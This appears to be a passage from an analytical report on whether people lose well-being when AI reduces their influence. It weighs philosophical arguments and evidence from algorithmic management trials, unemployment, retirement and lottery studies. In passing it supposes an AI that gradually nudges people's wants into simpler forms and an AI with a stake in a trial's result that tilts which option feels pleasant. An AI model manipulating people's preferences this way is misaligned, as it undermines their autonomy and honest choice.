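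Hedonists can also reply that people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it, and that someone who believes friendship or sailing matters for its own sake will probably enjoy it more. If so, people would have strong feelings against the machine even if pleasure were all that counted. This explains the feelings but hardly proves that they are mistaken. Calling a preference status quo bias doesn't prove that it is irrational either. Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that it can be reasonable to favour valuable things because they already exist, as most people do with their own friends.

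Nozick's argument is no longer decisive, but it still makes it likely that Carl is missing something valuable. Most people seem to think that a real life is better than an equally happy illusion, but about half would accept the illusion if it were much happier.

### Content with less

A person who has lost influence may honestly say that she doesn't miss it. On a simple desire theory she is then doing well, whatever made her content. But her contentment may be an adaptive preference. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated this with Aesop's fox, who decides that some grapes are sour because he can't reach them.

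Cholbi (2018), in *The Desire For Work As An Adaptive Preference*, points out that the fox is right to give up, since he can't reach the grapes by jumping. The fox's mistake is to think worse of the grapes when he has learned nothing new about them. A clerk who has followed prompts for ten years might make the same mistake if she says that running a shop is dull. The mathematician in the research case might also make it if she decides that choosing problems was never the interesting part of mathematics.

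*The Desire Machine* describes an extreme case of this, in which an imaginary device alters people's brains so that they want everything that actually happens. Nothing frustrates them, but they stop trying to change anything and sink into lethargy. A simple desire theory implies that they are doing very well, because they get all they want. The paper proposes that a satisfied desire should count for more the more its object is worth wanting. This avoids the conclusion that they are doing very well, but it gives up the idea that people's own wants determine what is good for them. An AI could produce something similar without surgery if years of small nudges made people's wants simpler, as they did in simulations.

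### The wish to be needed

Cholbi has the same suspicion about people who want to work. On his account, people form adaptive preferences under unjust conditions. The alternatives seem unthinkable to them, at least for people like them, and their overall verdict goes beyond what their particular judgments support.

Cholbi thinks the desire for work has both marks. Nearly everyone has to work to live decently, often for too little money and under rules they wouldn't accept from a government. People treat those who refuse as deviant, so few seriously consider a life without a job. Workers also rate their jobs better overall than they rate particular aspects of them. In a 2008 American study, 51% were satisfied with their jobs as a whole, but fewer than half were "very satisfied" with any of six aspects, such as hours, income and pensions. Cholbi concludes that if work becomes scarce, governments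 should give the desire for it less weight than other desires.

The evidence for the second mark is weak. "Satisfied" is a lower standard than "very satisfied", and the six aspects left out the work itself, so a nurse could reasonably love nursing and still complain about her pension.

Cholbi's argument is also about jobs, which are only one way of having influence. A person who no longer needed wages could lose interest in employment and still want their choices to make a difference to their children, choir or garden. This broader wish may not be an adaptation to an economy that required people to have jobs, even if the wish for a job is.

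### Telling the two apart

The clerk's contentment and the worker's devotion could both be adaptations, so a fair test shouldn't assume which preference is suspect. *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) argues that people who deliberately change what they want end up with preferences that fit together, while people with sour grapes don't. For example, a clerk who says she hates making decisions, but fights every week over what her choir will sing, may be fooling herself about not wanting a say in the shop. The test misses some cases, because a person who has given up on everything can have consistent preferences.

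Letting people try the alternative without penalty would be better. The clerk could run the shop for six months on guaranteed pay and then decide whether to go back to following prompts. Someone who can't imagine life without a job could take a year off on full pay, preferably at the same time as some friends so that she has company. If a person still has her old preference afterwards, and can say what she likes about it without disparaging the alternative, it is probably not sour grapes. John Stuart Mill ranked pleasures in a similar way, by relying on the judgment of people who had experienced both kinds.

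A trial like this may change what people want instead of revealing it, since anyone might come to like being in charge after six months of it. An AI with a stake in the result could also make one option more pleasant than it would normally be. And people who take a year off while everyone else has a job would learn little about living in a world where nobody has one, so a whole town would have to try it.

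### What influence is worth

If influence has some value of its own, people need a way to weigh it against comfort, health and safety. T. M. Scanlon doubts that any general theory could compare such different goods, because too much depends on context. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people do compare them when deciding whether to take a well-paid job far from their friends.

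For a hedonist, influence is worth exactly the pleasure it brings. A desire theorist can judge its value by what people would give up for it. The experiment on decision rights measured this for one small decision in a laboratory, but people who had got used to having no say might give up less. List theorists can say that influence and comfort are both good, but their list doesn't show how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

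They would have to decide how much influence is worth relative to comfort, and whether there is a minimum level of influence that comfort can't replace. For example, suppose one life scores 5 for comfort and 8 for influence, and another scores 9 for comfort and 2 for influence. If each point of influence is worth *w* points of comfort, the lives are worth 5 + 8*w* and 9 + 2*w*, so the second life is better if *w* is less than two thirds. But if no amount of comfort can make up for an influence score below 3, the second life is worse whatever *w* is.

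A thought experiment about an oyster gives some support for a minimum. Asked to choose between eighty years as a human and the life of an oyster with very faint pleasures, many people would choose the human life however long the oyster lived. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) proposes something similar for whole societies. Ruan treats "agency" as one of several parts of a good life and argues that gains in one part can't make up for a critical loss in another. Ruan also wants governments not just to count jobs but to ask what will replace each thing that work provides, such as company, status and a structure for the day.

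A strict minimum seems wrong for people who are suffering badly. In De Brigard's study, 21 of the 24 students in the prison group would have kept an entirely simulated life to stay out of jail. The Rotman Institute of Philosophy suggests that an experience machine might be a reasonable choice for someone terminally ill and in pain, though perhaps not if it cut her off from people she loved.

Health and safety probably outweigh influence when people lack them, but matter less once people have plenty. A labourer with a dangerous job and no savings could gain a great deal by giving up some say over his days. A healthy millionaire would gain little by giving up the same amount for a softer bed. People often don't have to give up influence to become better off. A lump sum, for example, can make a woman rich without reducing her influence over her income.

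### The case for a safe life

Influence over an outcome includes the power to make it go badly. In the eighteenth century, a mother had some influence over whether her child died of smallpox, because she could keep him away from a sick neighbour. Parents today have none, because the disease is gone, and nobody wants that influence back. Adam has more influence than Ben only because his patients are less safe. If a good outcome is guaranteed, it no longer depends on anyone, so people should be glad to lose influence over the things they fear most.

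Being needed is also a burden. A surgeon on call can't drink at her daughter's wedding. In a safe and rich world where no patient's life depended on her, she could spend the evening with her friends, learn the cello without having to play it well, and watch her grandchildren grow up. Such a life could include pleasure, friendship and knowledge, which are most of what makes a life go well under any theory of welfare.

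She would not lose all her influence either. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* describes the French court, where people went to the theatre to see who else was there and what their clothes implied about some factional quarrel. The picture is unattractive and relies on one disappointed man's recollections, but courtiers with no productive work evidently had plenty of influence over one another. In a kinder society, how a friend's birthday went would still depend on who came. De Brigard (2025) notes in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that people find meaning and fulfilment even in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

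This is a strong case for guaranteeing that people survive, stay healthy and have enough money, but a much weaker one for guaranteeing things that are good partly because somebody chose them. Hardly anyone would object to an AI that made sure their children never caught smallpox, but many would object to one that made sure they married the right person.

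## Evidence from people with little control over their work or income

Even someone who thinks influence has no value in itself should care whether people who lack it become ill or unhappy. Nobody has yet spent years doing whatever an AI chose for them, but many people have worked for decades in jobs where they decided almost nothing. Others have lost jobs they wanted to keep or lived on money that somebody else provided.

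### High demands and little control

In the late 1970s Robert Karasek proposed that hard work damages people's health mainly when they have little control over it. His model looks at two features of a job. Demands include workload and time pressure. Control includes the authority to make decisions and the chance to use and develop skills. Together they give four kinds of job:

| | Little control | Plenty of control |
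|---|---|---|
| High demands | Job strain: a picker racing to keep up with a scanner | Active: a surgeon |
| Low demands | Passive: a guard watching an empty car park | Relaxed: a gardener who sets her own pace |

An AI manager could put the clerk in the shop case in any of these situations. The part-timer at Andon Market seems to have had a relaxed job, but a manager that sent one instruction after another and detected every pause would cause job strain.

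Researchers usually measure job strain with a questionnaire that asks, for example, whether people have enough time for their work and how much freedom they have to make decisions. Anyone who scores above the median for demands and below the median for control counts as having job strain. "Little control" therefore means less control than the median person in the same study, which could be a fair amount in one workforce and almost none in another.

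The Whitehall II study began following British civil servants in 1985. Among 10,250 people without heart disease at the start, 382 later had a first heart attack or died of coronary heart disease. People with job strain, meaning high demands combined with low control, had a 45% higher risk than others of the same age and sex, with a plausible range of 11% to 89%. This result doesn't show the effect of low control by itself.

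Kivimäki, Nyberg and colleagues (2012), in *Job strain as a risk factor for coronary heart disease*, pooled Whitehall II with 12 other European studies. That gave them 197,473 people, of whom 15% had job strain, and 2,358 heart attacks or deaths over an average of seven and a half years. Their estimate depended on which results they included and what they adjusted for:

| Results included | Extra risk with job strain |
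|---|---|
| Whitehall II alone | 45% |
| Three studies with published results, including Whitehall II | 43% |
| Ten studies with unpublished results | 16% |
| All 13 studies | 23% |
| All 13, leaving out the first three years | 31% |
| All 13, also adjusted for social class | 17% |

The gap between published and unpublished results suggests that researchers were more likely to publish when they found a strong link. Leaving out the first three years deals with a separate problem, which is that people in the early stages of heart disease sometimes cut their hours. Their jobs may then look less demanding shortly before a heart attack, which would hide part of any real effect.

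Even a 23% increase in risk is small for any one worker. About 16 in every 10,000 people in these studies had a heart attack or died of heart disease each year, so job strain would add three or four cases. If job strain causes the disease, it accounts for about 3.4% of cases in these workforces. Kivimäki and colleagues cite 36% as the corresponding figure for smoking.

### Control or social class

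People with little control at work also tend to have less money and less education, both of which are associated with heart disease. If those differences explain the link between low control and heart disease, letting workers make more decisions would not lower their risk.

Kivimäki and colleagues tried to separate the effects of job strain and poverty by sorting people into three classes, mostly by job title. Adjusting for class reduced the extra risk from 23% to 17%. They also found extra risk within each class, including 24% in the lowest and 65% in the highest, although the latter figure was very uncertain. This is hard to explain if job strain is only a sign of poverty. But three classes are a crude measure, and people in the same class can differ a lot in income and schooling.

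A much larger Danish study gives more reason for doubt. In *Persistent and changing job strain and risk of coronary heart disease*, Rugulies, Framke and colleagues (2020) followed 1.6 million employees. They measured strain with a job exposure matrix, which gives everyone in an occupation the typical level for that occupation, rather than by asking each person, so gloomy people couldn't affect the result by describing their jobs more negatively. Job strain was associated with a 10% higher risk of coronary heart disease.

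Two other results make it doubtful that strain was the cause. People whose job strain had just ended and people whose strain had just begun both had a 20% higher risk in the following year than people who had none in either year. Perhaps changing jobs is stressful, or people leave hard jobs when they start to feel ill. Bonde, Skaaby and colleagues (2026) also report, in *The demands–control–support work stress model and risk of ischemic heart disease*, that the link between strain and heart disease in the Danish study disappeared once the analysis adjusted for education as well as income.

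Defenders of Karasek's model can reply that adjusting for class may hide a real effect. Job titles partly measure control, because managers make many more decisions than cleaners do. Comparing managers only with managers, and cleaners only with cleaners, removes much of the difference in control that researchers want to study. This argument is fair for job titles but weaker for education, since most people finish school before they start the job that supposedly harms them.

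Bonde and colleagues reviewed 26 studies, all of which adjusted for some measure of class. On average, job strain was associated with a 14% higher risk of heart disease, low control alone with a 10% higher risk, and high demands alone with a 3% higher risk, which could easily be due to chance. Three studies tested whether high demands and low control do more harm together than their separate effects would predict, as Karasek's model implies, and none found clear evidence of this. The extra risk from job strain was 18% when workers described their own jobs and 6% when researchers used job exposure matrices. A matrix can miss differences between people with the same occupation, so 6% may be too low.

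The reviewers concluded that the evidence for a causal effect on heart disease is limited and that any real effect is probably small. Nobody has run a large trial that gave some workers more control and then tracked their heart health. For now, the clerk has stronger reasons to want a say in her work than lowering her risk of heart disease.

### How common algorithmic management is

People joined Kivimäki's studies between 1985 and 2006, so nearly all of them had human managers. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has since surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about 15 kinds of software that help manage workers. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm provided at least one kind, compared with 76% to 81% in the four European countries and a smaller share in Japan.

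A firm with a single tool may have changed very little, so the number of tools is more informative. In the United States, 76% of managers reported ten or more tools, while European firms most often had three to five.

In the OECD working paper *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, managers often thought the tools improved their decisions and made their own jobs more satisfying. They also worried that it was unclear who was accountable, that they couldn't easily follow the software's logic, and that it didn't protect workers' health well enough. These worries are credible because managers who chose or used such software have little reason to exaggerate its faults. But managers' answers are weak evidence of how their staff feel. In a survey of Finnish employees reported by the think tank FEPS, fewer than half were satisfied with what their employer told them about such systems or felt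 they could influence how it used them.

### Trials of algorithmic managers

Workers sometimes prefer to get their tasks from software. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes a 15-day warehouse experiment run with the Chinese company Alibaba. A machine that supposedly used an algorithm gave half the workers their lists of items to pick, and a person gave the other half theirs. The same rule assigned the lists in both groups.

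The workers who got their lists from the machine thought the process was fairer by about one standard deviation, a very large difference. They also picked 16% to 18% more efficiently. The effect lasted beyond the first day, and the researchers found it again with other workers. Since the same rule produced both groups' lists, the benefit must have come from how the workers saw the process. They may have suspected a human distributor of saving the easy lists for friends.

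Volunteers who wrote messages for a food charity reacted in the opposite way. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) told some of 1,491 volunteers that people would judge how well their message raised money, and told others that an AI would. The volunteers thought the AI was less fair, less transparent and worse at recognizing a good message. Those less committed to the cause spent 12% to 14% less time writing if they expected an AI judge. More committed volunteers worked just as long either way. The difference remained even when volunteers were paid for good messages or told that the AI would look for sympathetic and moving ones.

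The two results are consistent if people mind software less when a task needs no judgment. It is easy to see how a machine might hand out lists fairly, but the volunteers doubted that it could judge whether a message was touching. Abel and colleagues found that this doubt explained more of the lost effort than worries about fairness. The clerk may therefore accept an AI's rota more readily than its opinion of her window display.

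Software can treat people badly even when it seems fair. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built a workplace inside the video game Minecraft. The 382 players each had three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe. After each attempt, a manager rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, and these ratings paid nothing, 20 cents and 50 cents respectively.

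Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI that followed rules written by people paid 18 cents, yet the researchers found no sign that its workers felt less fairly treated or less motivated. A second AI paid 11 cents, and its workers' motivation and sense of fair treatment both fell. When human managers rated workers after getting advice from the first AI, the workers again resented ratings lower than the ones they had given themselves.

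People seem to take less offence at a low rating from a machine, at least up to a point. That is convenient for an employer, but resentment also helps stop managers from exploiting people. A clerk who isn't offended by a pay cut is still poorer, and she is less likely to challenge it. The players also couldn't talk to one another, so they had no way to find out what others earned or to complain together.

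In a government office in Peru, assigning work by algorithm seems to have made people less productive. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied 95 legal analysts who handled 1,405 cases against firms accused of breaking environmental rules. Managers assigned cases to some analysts, and an algorithm assigned them to the rest. Analysts finished about 40% of cases on time when managers assigned them, and the share was about five percentage points lower when the algorithm did. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

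The algorithm had information about deadlines and the difficulty of each case, but little about the analysts, 34 of whom the agency had not yet hired when it ran the algorithm. Managers knew who wrote well and who could cope with a complicated case. They also had fewer analysts than usual to consider during the experiment, so the results may slightly overstate how well managers do. The mathematician in the research case would have a similar problem with an AI that had plenty of information about lemmas but none about her, although an AI that had worked with her for years should do much better than the agency's algorithm.

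The algorithm also suggested completion dates for some cases, and these made analysts about four percentage points more likely to finish on time. Most of the benefit came in cases that a manager had assigned. Analysts could ignore the dates, so the more successful use of the software also took less control away from them.

These experiments differ a great deal in length and in what they measured:

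| Experiment | What the software did | Length | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Handed out lists of items | 15 days | Fairness, efficiency |
| Abel and colleagues | Judged messages | About 10 minutes, with a follow-up a week later | Effort, quality, opinions of the judge |
| Dong and colleagues | Rated and paid workers | About 40 minutes | Fairness, motivation |
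| Ferreira and Cermeño León | Assigned legal cases | About 5 months | Cases finished, quality |

None of the four trials measured well-being. Fairness and motivation are related to it, but a person can think her manager is fair and work hard while disliking most of her life. The longest trial used only office records, so it can't show whether the analysts minded.

### Arguing with ClueBot

Unlike most of these workers, the people Jason Thatcher and colleagues studied had a way to change the software. The research was published in MIS Quarterly in January 2026, and Leeds School of Business' *The rise of the bot boss* (2026) describes its findings about ClueBot, a program that Wikipedia introduced in 2010 to delete vandalism. ClueBot caught about 70% of the edits that people had identified as vandalism, and it could overrule human contributors. The researchers read weeks of public debate among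 editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders about whether to approve ClueBot.

Contributors objected to having a bot judge their work. They couldn't change the bot themselves, but they could complain to a committee, which could raise the matter with the developers. The developers then refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and set up a formal way to challenge its decisions. Over time it made fewer mistakes.

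This is a case study of one bot from 2010, so it can't show how people in general react to modern AI. But it shows an appeals process working when someone other than the complainant had the power to change the software. Wikipedia also had a strong reason to listen, because it depends on volunteers who can leave whenever they like. That gives them more leverage than a clerk with rent to pay has over her employer, while a sailor whom nobody needs has no leverage at all.

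### What people lose with a job

People can also lose control by having no work at all. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on people who don't work, or don't need to, for what it suggests about a future with advanced AI. The four reviewers, who work at Google DeepMind, looked for the most informative studies on each group and did not try to cover them all.

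Psychologists have two main explanations for why unemployment makes people miserable. Marie Jahoda argued in 1981 that employment has a manifest purpose, which is to earn a living, and five latent benefits that nobody set out to provide:

- a structure for the day
- contact with other people
- status and an identity
- regular activity
- a share in some collective purpose

She argued that unemployed people suffer mainly because they lose these. David Fryer replied in 1986 that the main cause is lost income. Someone who doesn't know whether she can pay next month's bills can't make plans, so she has less power to direct her own life.

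In a world where AI supports everyone, a generous income should prevent most of the harm if Fryer is right, but if Jahoda is right, people with plenty of money could still become depressed unless they found the latent benefits somewhere else.

Peter Creed and S. R. Macintyre compared the two accounts among unemployed Australians in 2001. Chan and colleagues report that financial strain was the best predictor of how badly people felt. Status, time structure and collective purpose also helped predict it, but social contact and regular activity did not. Both accounts therefore seem partly right. However, Creed and Macintyre surveyed people only once, so some may have felt short of purpose because they were depressed, rather than the other way round.

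Studies across Europe help explain the result for social contact. They have found that unemployed people see friends and family about as much as others do, but take less part in clubs and outings that cost money. This pattern fits Fryer's explanation better than Jahoda's.

### When a plant closes

Comparing unemployed people with employed people is misleading, because illness and depression can cause people to lose their jobs. Economists therefore study plant closures, in which healthy and sick workers lose their jobs together. Martin Browning and Eskil Heinesen did this in Denmark and, according to Chan and colleagues, found that mortality was 79% higher in the year people lost their jobs and still 11% higher 20 years later. The workers were also more likely to attempt suicide, and to die or need hospital treatment because of alcohol, traffic accidents or mental illness.

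These percentages are relative to a low baseline, since few people of working age die in a given year. They are still alarming, given Denmark's generous welfare state. Public support does seem to help. Another study the reviewers cite found that after plant closures, depression rose almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones. Savings protected Americans but made no clear difference in Europe, which suggests that public support protected workers there instead.

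Unemployment clearly lowers people's satisfaction with their lives, but some research finds that unemployed people's day-to-day mood is about as good as that of people with jobs. This is probably because many people don't enjoy working and unemployed people have more time for leisure. A hedonist would therefore see much less harm in unemployment than someone who thinks welfare depends on getting what one wants.

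If universities dismissed mathematicians because AI proves theorems faster, those mathematicians would be in much the same position as the Danish workers. The mathematician in the research case differs from them because she keeps her work.

### Lottery winners

People who win a lot of money can leave work without becoming poor. In American and Swedish studies of lottery winners, between 85% and 89% kept working, according to Chan and colleagues. In 2026 dollars, the average prize was just under $400,000 in the Swedish study and as much as $7.2 million in one of the American ones. Winners were more likely to keep working if work was central to how they saw themselves or they had a rewarding job.

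Many of the winners used the money to work less. Some in Sweden took a few weeks of unpaid leave, and others worked shorter hours. This is good evidence that many people want something from work besides wages and would like more control over how much they work.

Studies of lottery winners are weaker evidence that people would want work that nobody needed. A nurse who wins the lottery and keeps working still has patients who need her. Her friends still have jobs, so she might be lonely at home on weekdays if she quit. The studies also record what winners chose, which might reflect an adaptive preference. They don't show that those who kept working were happier for it.

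### Retiring by choice

The experience of retired people suggests that not everyone needs a job. In reviews of several large American surveys, more than 90% of retirees were satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people through retirement, well-being hardly changed for about 70%, fell and then recovered for about 25%, and rose for about 5%. The study found no group whose well-being fell and stayed low, but it included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring.

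The exceptions are people who had to stop working. Between 20% and 30% of retirees say they were forced out, for example by an employer, bad health or a relative who needed care. They report worse physical and mental health than people who retired by choice, even after researchers account for income, previous health and type of job.

Chan and colleagues take this as evidence that choice itself matters. It probably does, but the comparison can't quite prove it. Whether a retirement counts as "forced" depends partly on how people describe it, and someone who is unhappy in retirement may be more likely to say she was forced out. Bad health can also force a person to retire and then keep making her unhappy in ways that a survey doesn't fully record.

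Retirement has some drawbacks even for people who like it. Studies that compare countries with different retirement ages suggest that retiring early worsens people's memory and thinking, which fits with Kohn and Schooler's findings on complex jobs. Retirees also lose a little of their sense of purpose on average, although those leaving hard, badly paid jobs with little autonomy often gain some.

Voluntary work seems to make up for part of this, and older people who volunteer for as little as an hour a week do better. The benefit is greater when they feel appreciated. Healthier and more sociable people are more likely to volunteer, which may exaggerate the effect.

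Retirees are probably most like the sailor in the open version of the challenge case. They have time, enough money and unpaid projects. But most had a career first and may think they have earned a rest. A man who took up sailing at 25 because no one would ever need his labour would have no career to look back on.

### State jobs in the Gulf

For many years, the oil-rich Gulf states gave a large share of their citizens well-paid government jobs. In 2001 the public sector employed more than 60% of working citizens in most of these states, and 90% in the United Arab Emirates. Across Arab countries, people with public jobs say they are happier and more satisfied than people with private ones. Young people in the Gulf often preferred to wait for a government job rather than take a job in a private firm.

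The state jobs offered higher pay, more security and lighter work, which might make nearly anyone happier. The comparison therefore shows little about whether having a job matters when the work isn't needed, and this weakens its apparent support for state jobs as an answer to automation. People who get such sought-after posts may also have already had better connections or education.

During the Great Depression, the US government employed young men in conservation work through the Civilian Conservation Corps. According to a study that Chan and colleagues cite, taking part added about a year to the men's lives and 4.6% to their lifetime earnings, but didn't affect their wages or employment in the short run. Trials of AI managers that last only a few weeks or months could miss long-term effects like these, good or bad.

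The Gulf also shows what can happen to people who depend on one provider. After oil prices crashed in 2014, Gulf governments tried to move citizens into private-sector jobs and cut subsidies on necessities. They often responded to protests with more repression. The citizens had been comfortable, but they had little power to keep what they had. The mathematician would be in a similar position if a single AI supplied both her problems and her salary.

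### Dependent spouses

A husband or wife without an income depends on their spouse rather than on the state. Mothers' welfare seems to depend most on whether they have the arrangement they want. In one study, mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job were doing worst, even compared with mothers who had to work for the money but would rather have been at home.

That result supports choice as an explanation, but some of those mothers may be at home because of something that could itself make them unhappy, such as caring for a disabled child.

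Depending on a partner is riskier when a marriage goes wrong. Chan and colleagues cite research finding that women with jobs are more likely to leave unhappy marriages but no more likely to leave happy ones. After a divorce past the age of 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average and men's by 21%, partly because many women gave up years of earnings to raise children. This is an everyday example of the republican worry about a kind master, since a wife may be content for 30 years and find out how little power she had only when she wants to leave.

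A sailor whom the AI supports is worse off in one way than a woman who runs a home and raises children. Her family needs her work, which gives her some bargaining power, but the AI doesn't depend on him for anything.

### Selection, income and stigma

The groups resemble the three cases only in part:

| Group | Closest case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with job strain | The clerk | Nearly all had human managers |
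| People who lose their jobs | The mathematician, if AI had ended her career | They lose income and standing as well as work |
| Lottery winners | The mathematician | Employers still need what they do |
| People who retire by choice | The sailor, open version | Most have already had a career |
| Gulf public employees | The mathematician, if the AI also pays her | The jobs came with unusually good pay and security |
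| Dependent spouses | The sailor, if the AI also supports him | Their families need them |

No group resembles the sailor on the secret voyage. Surveys can measure how people feel about not being needed only if those people know they aren't needed.

Selection, meaning that different sorts of people end up in different groups, affects some rows more than others. Luck mostly decides who is affected by plant closures and lotteries, so selection is a small problem there, although only people who buy tickets can win a lottery. It is a serious problem for retirees and spouses, who often choose their situation because it suits them. Their contentment shows that some people can live well without paid work, but it doesn't show that someone who would hate that life would come to like it.

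Evidence from unemployed people makes an AI-supported future look worse than it should, because unemployment often leaves people poor and such a future might not. Evidence from the Gulf makes it look better than it should, because it comes from people with incomes that such a future might not provide. Lottery winners are the best guide to what people do when money stops being a problem, but there are few of them and they live among people who still have to work.

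Stigma may be the hardest factor to allow for. In 2014 Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb reported that unemployed Germans became noticeably more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. Neither income nor routine can therefore explain the improvement. Retirement did mean that they were no longer expected to have a job. Jahoda's account can explain this better than Fryer's because her list includes status, but these people regained status without working.

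If that much of the misery of unemployment comes from breaking a social rule, the misery might fade once hardly anyone had a job. A British study gives some support for this, because unemployment hurt people less when their partner, or many people of their own sex in the same region, were also unemployed. But the Danish plant closures raised mortality more where local unemployment was high. People there may have felt less ashamed, but they still had bills to pay and fewer jobs to apply for. Chan and colleagues expect the old attitudes to last for some time if AI puts only some people out of work, so the first people whose work is no longer needed may have the hardest time.
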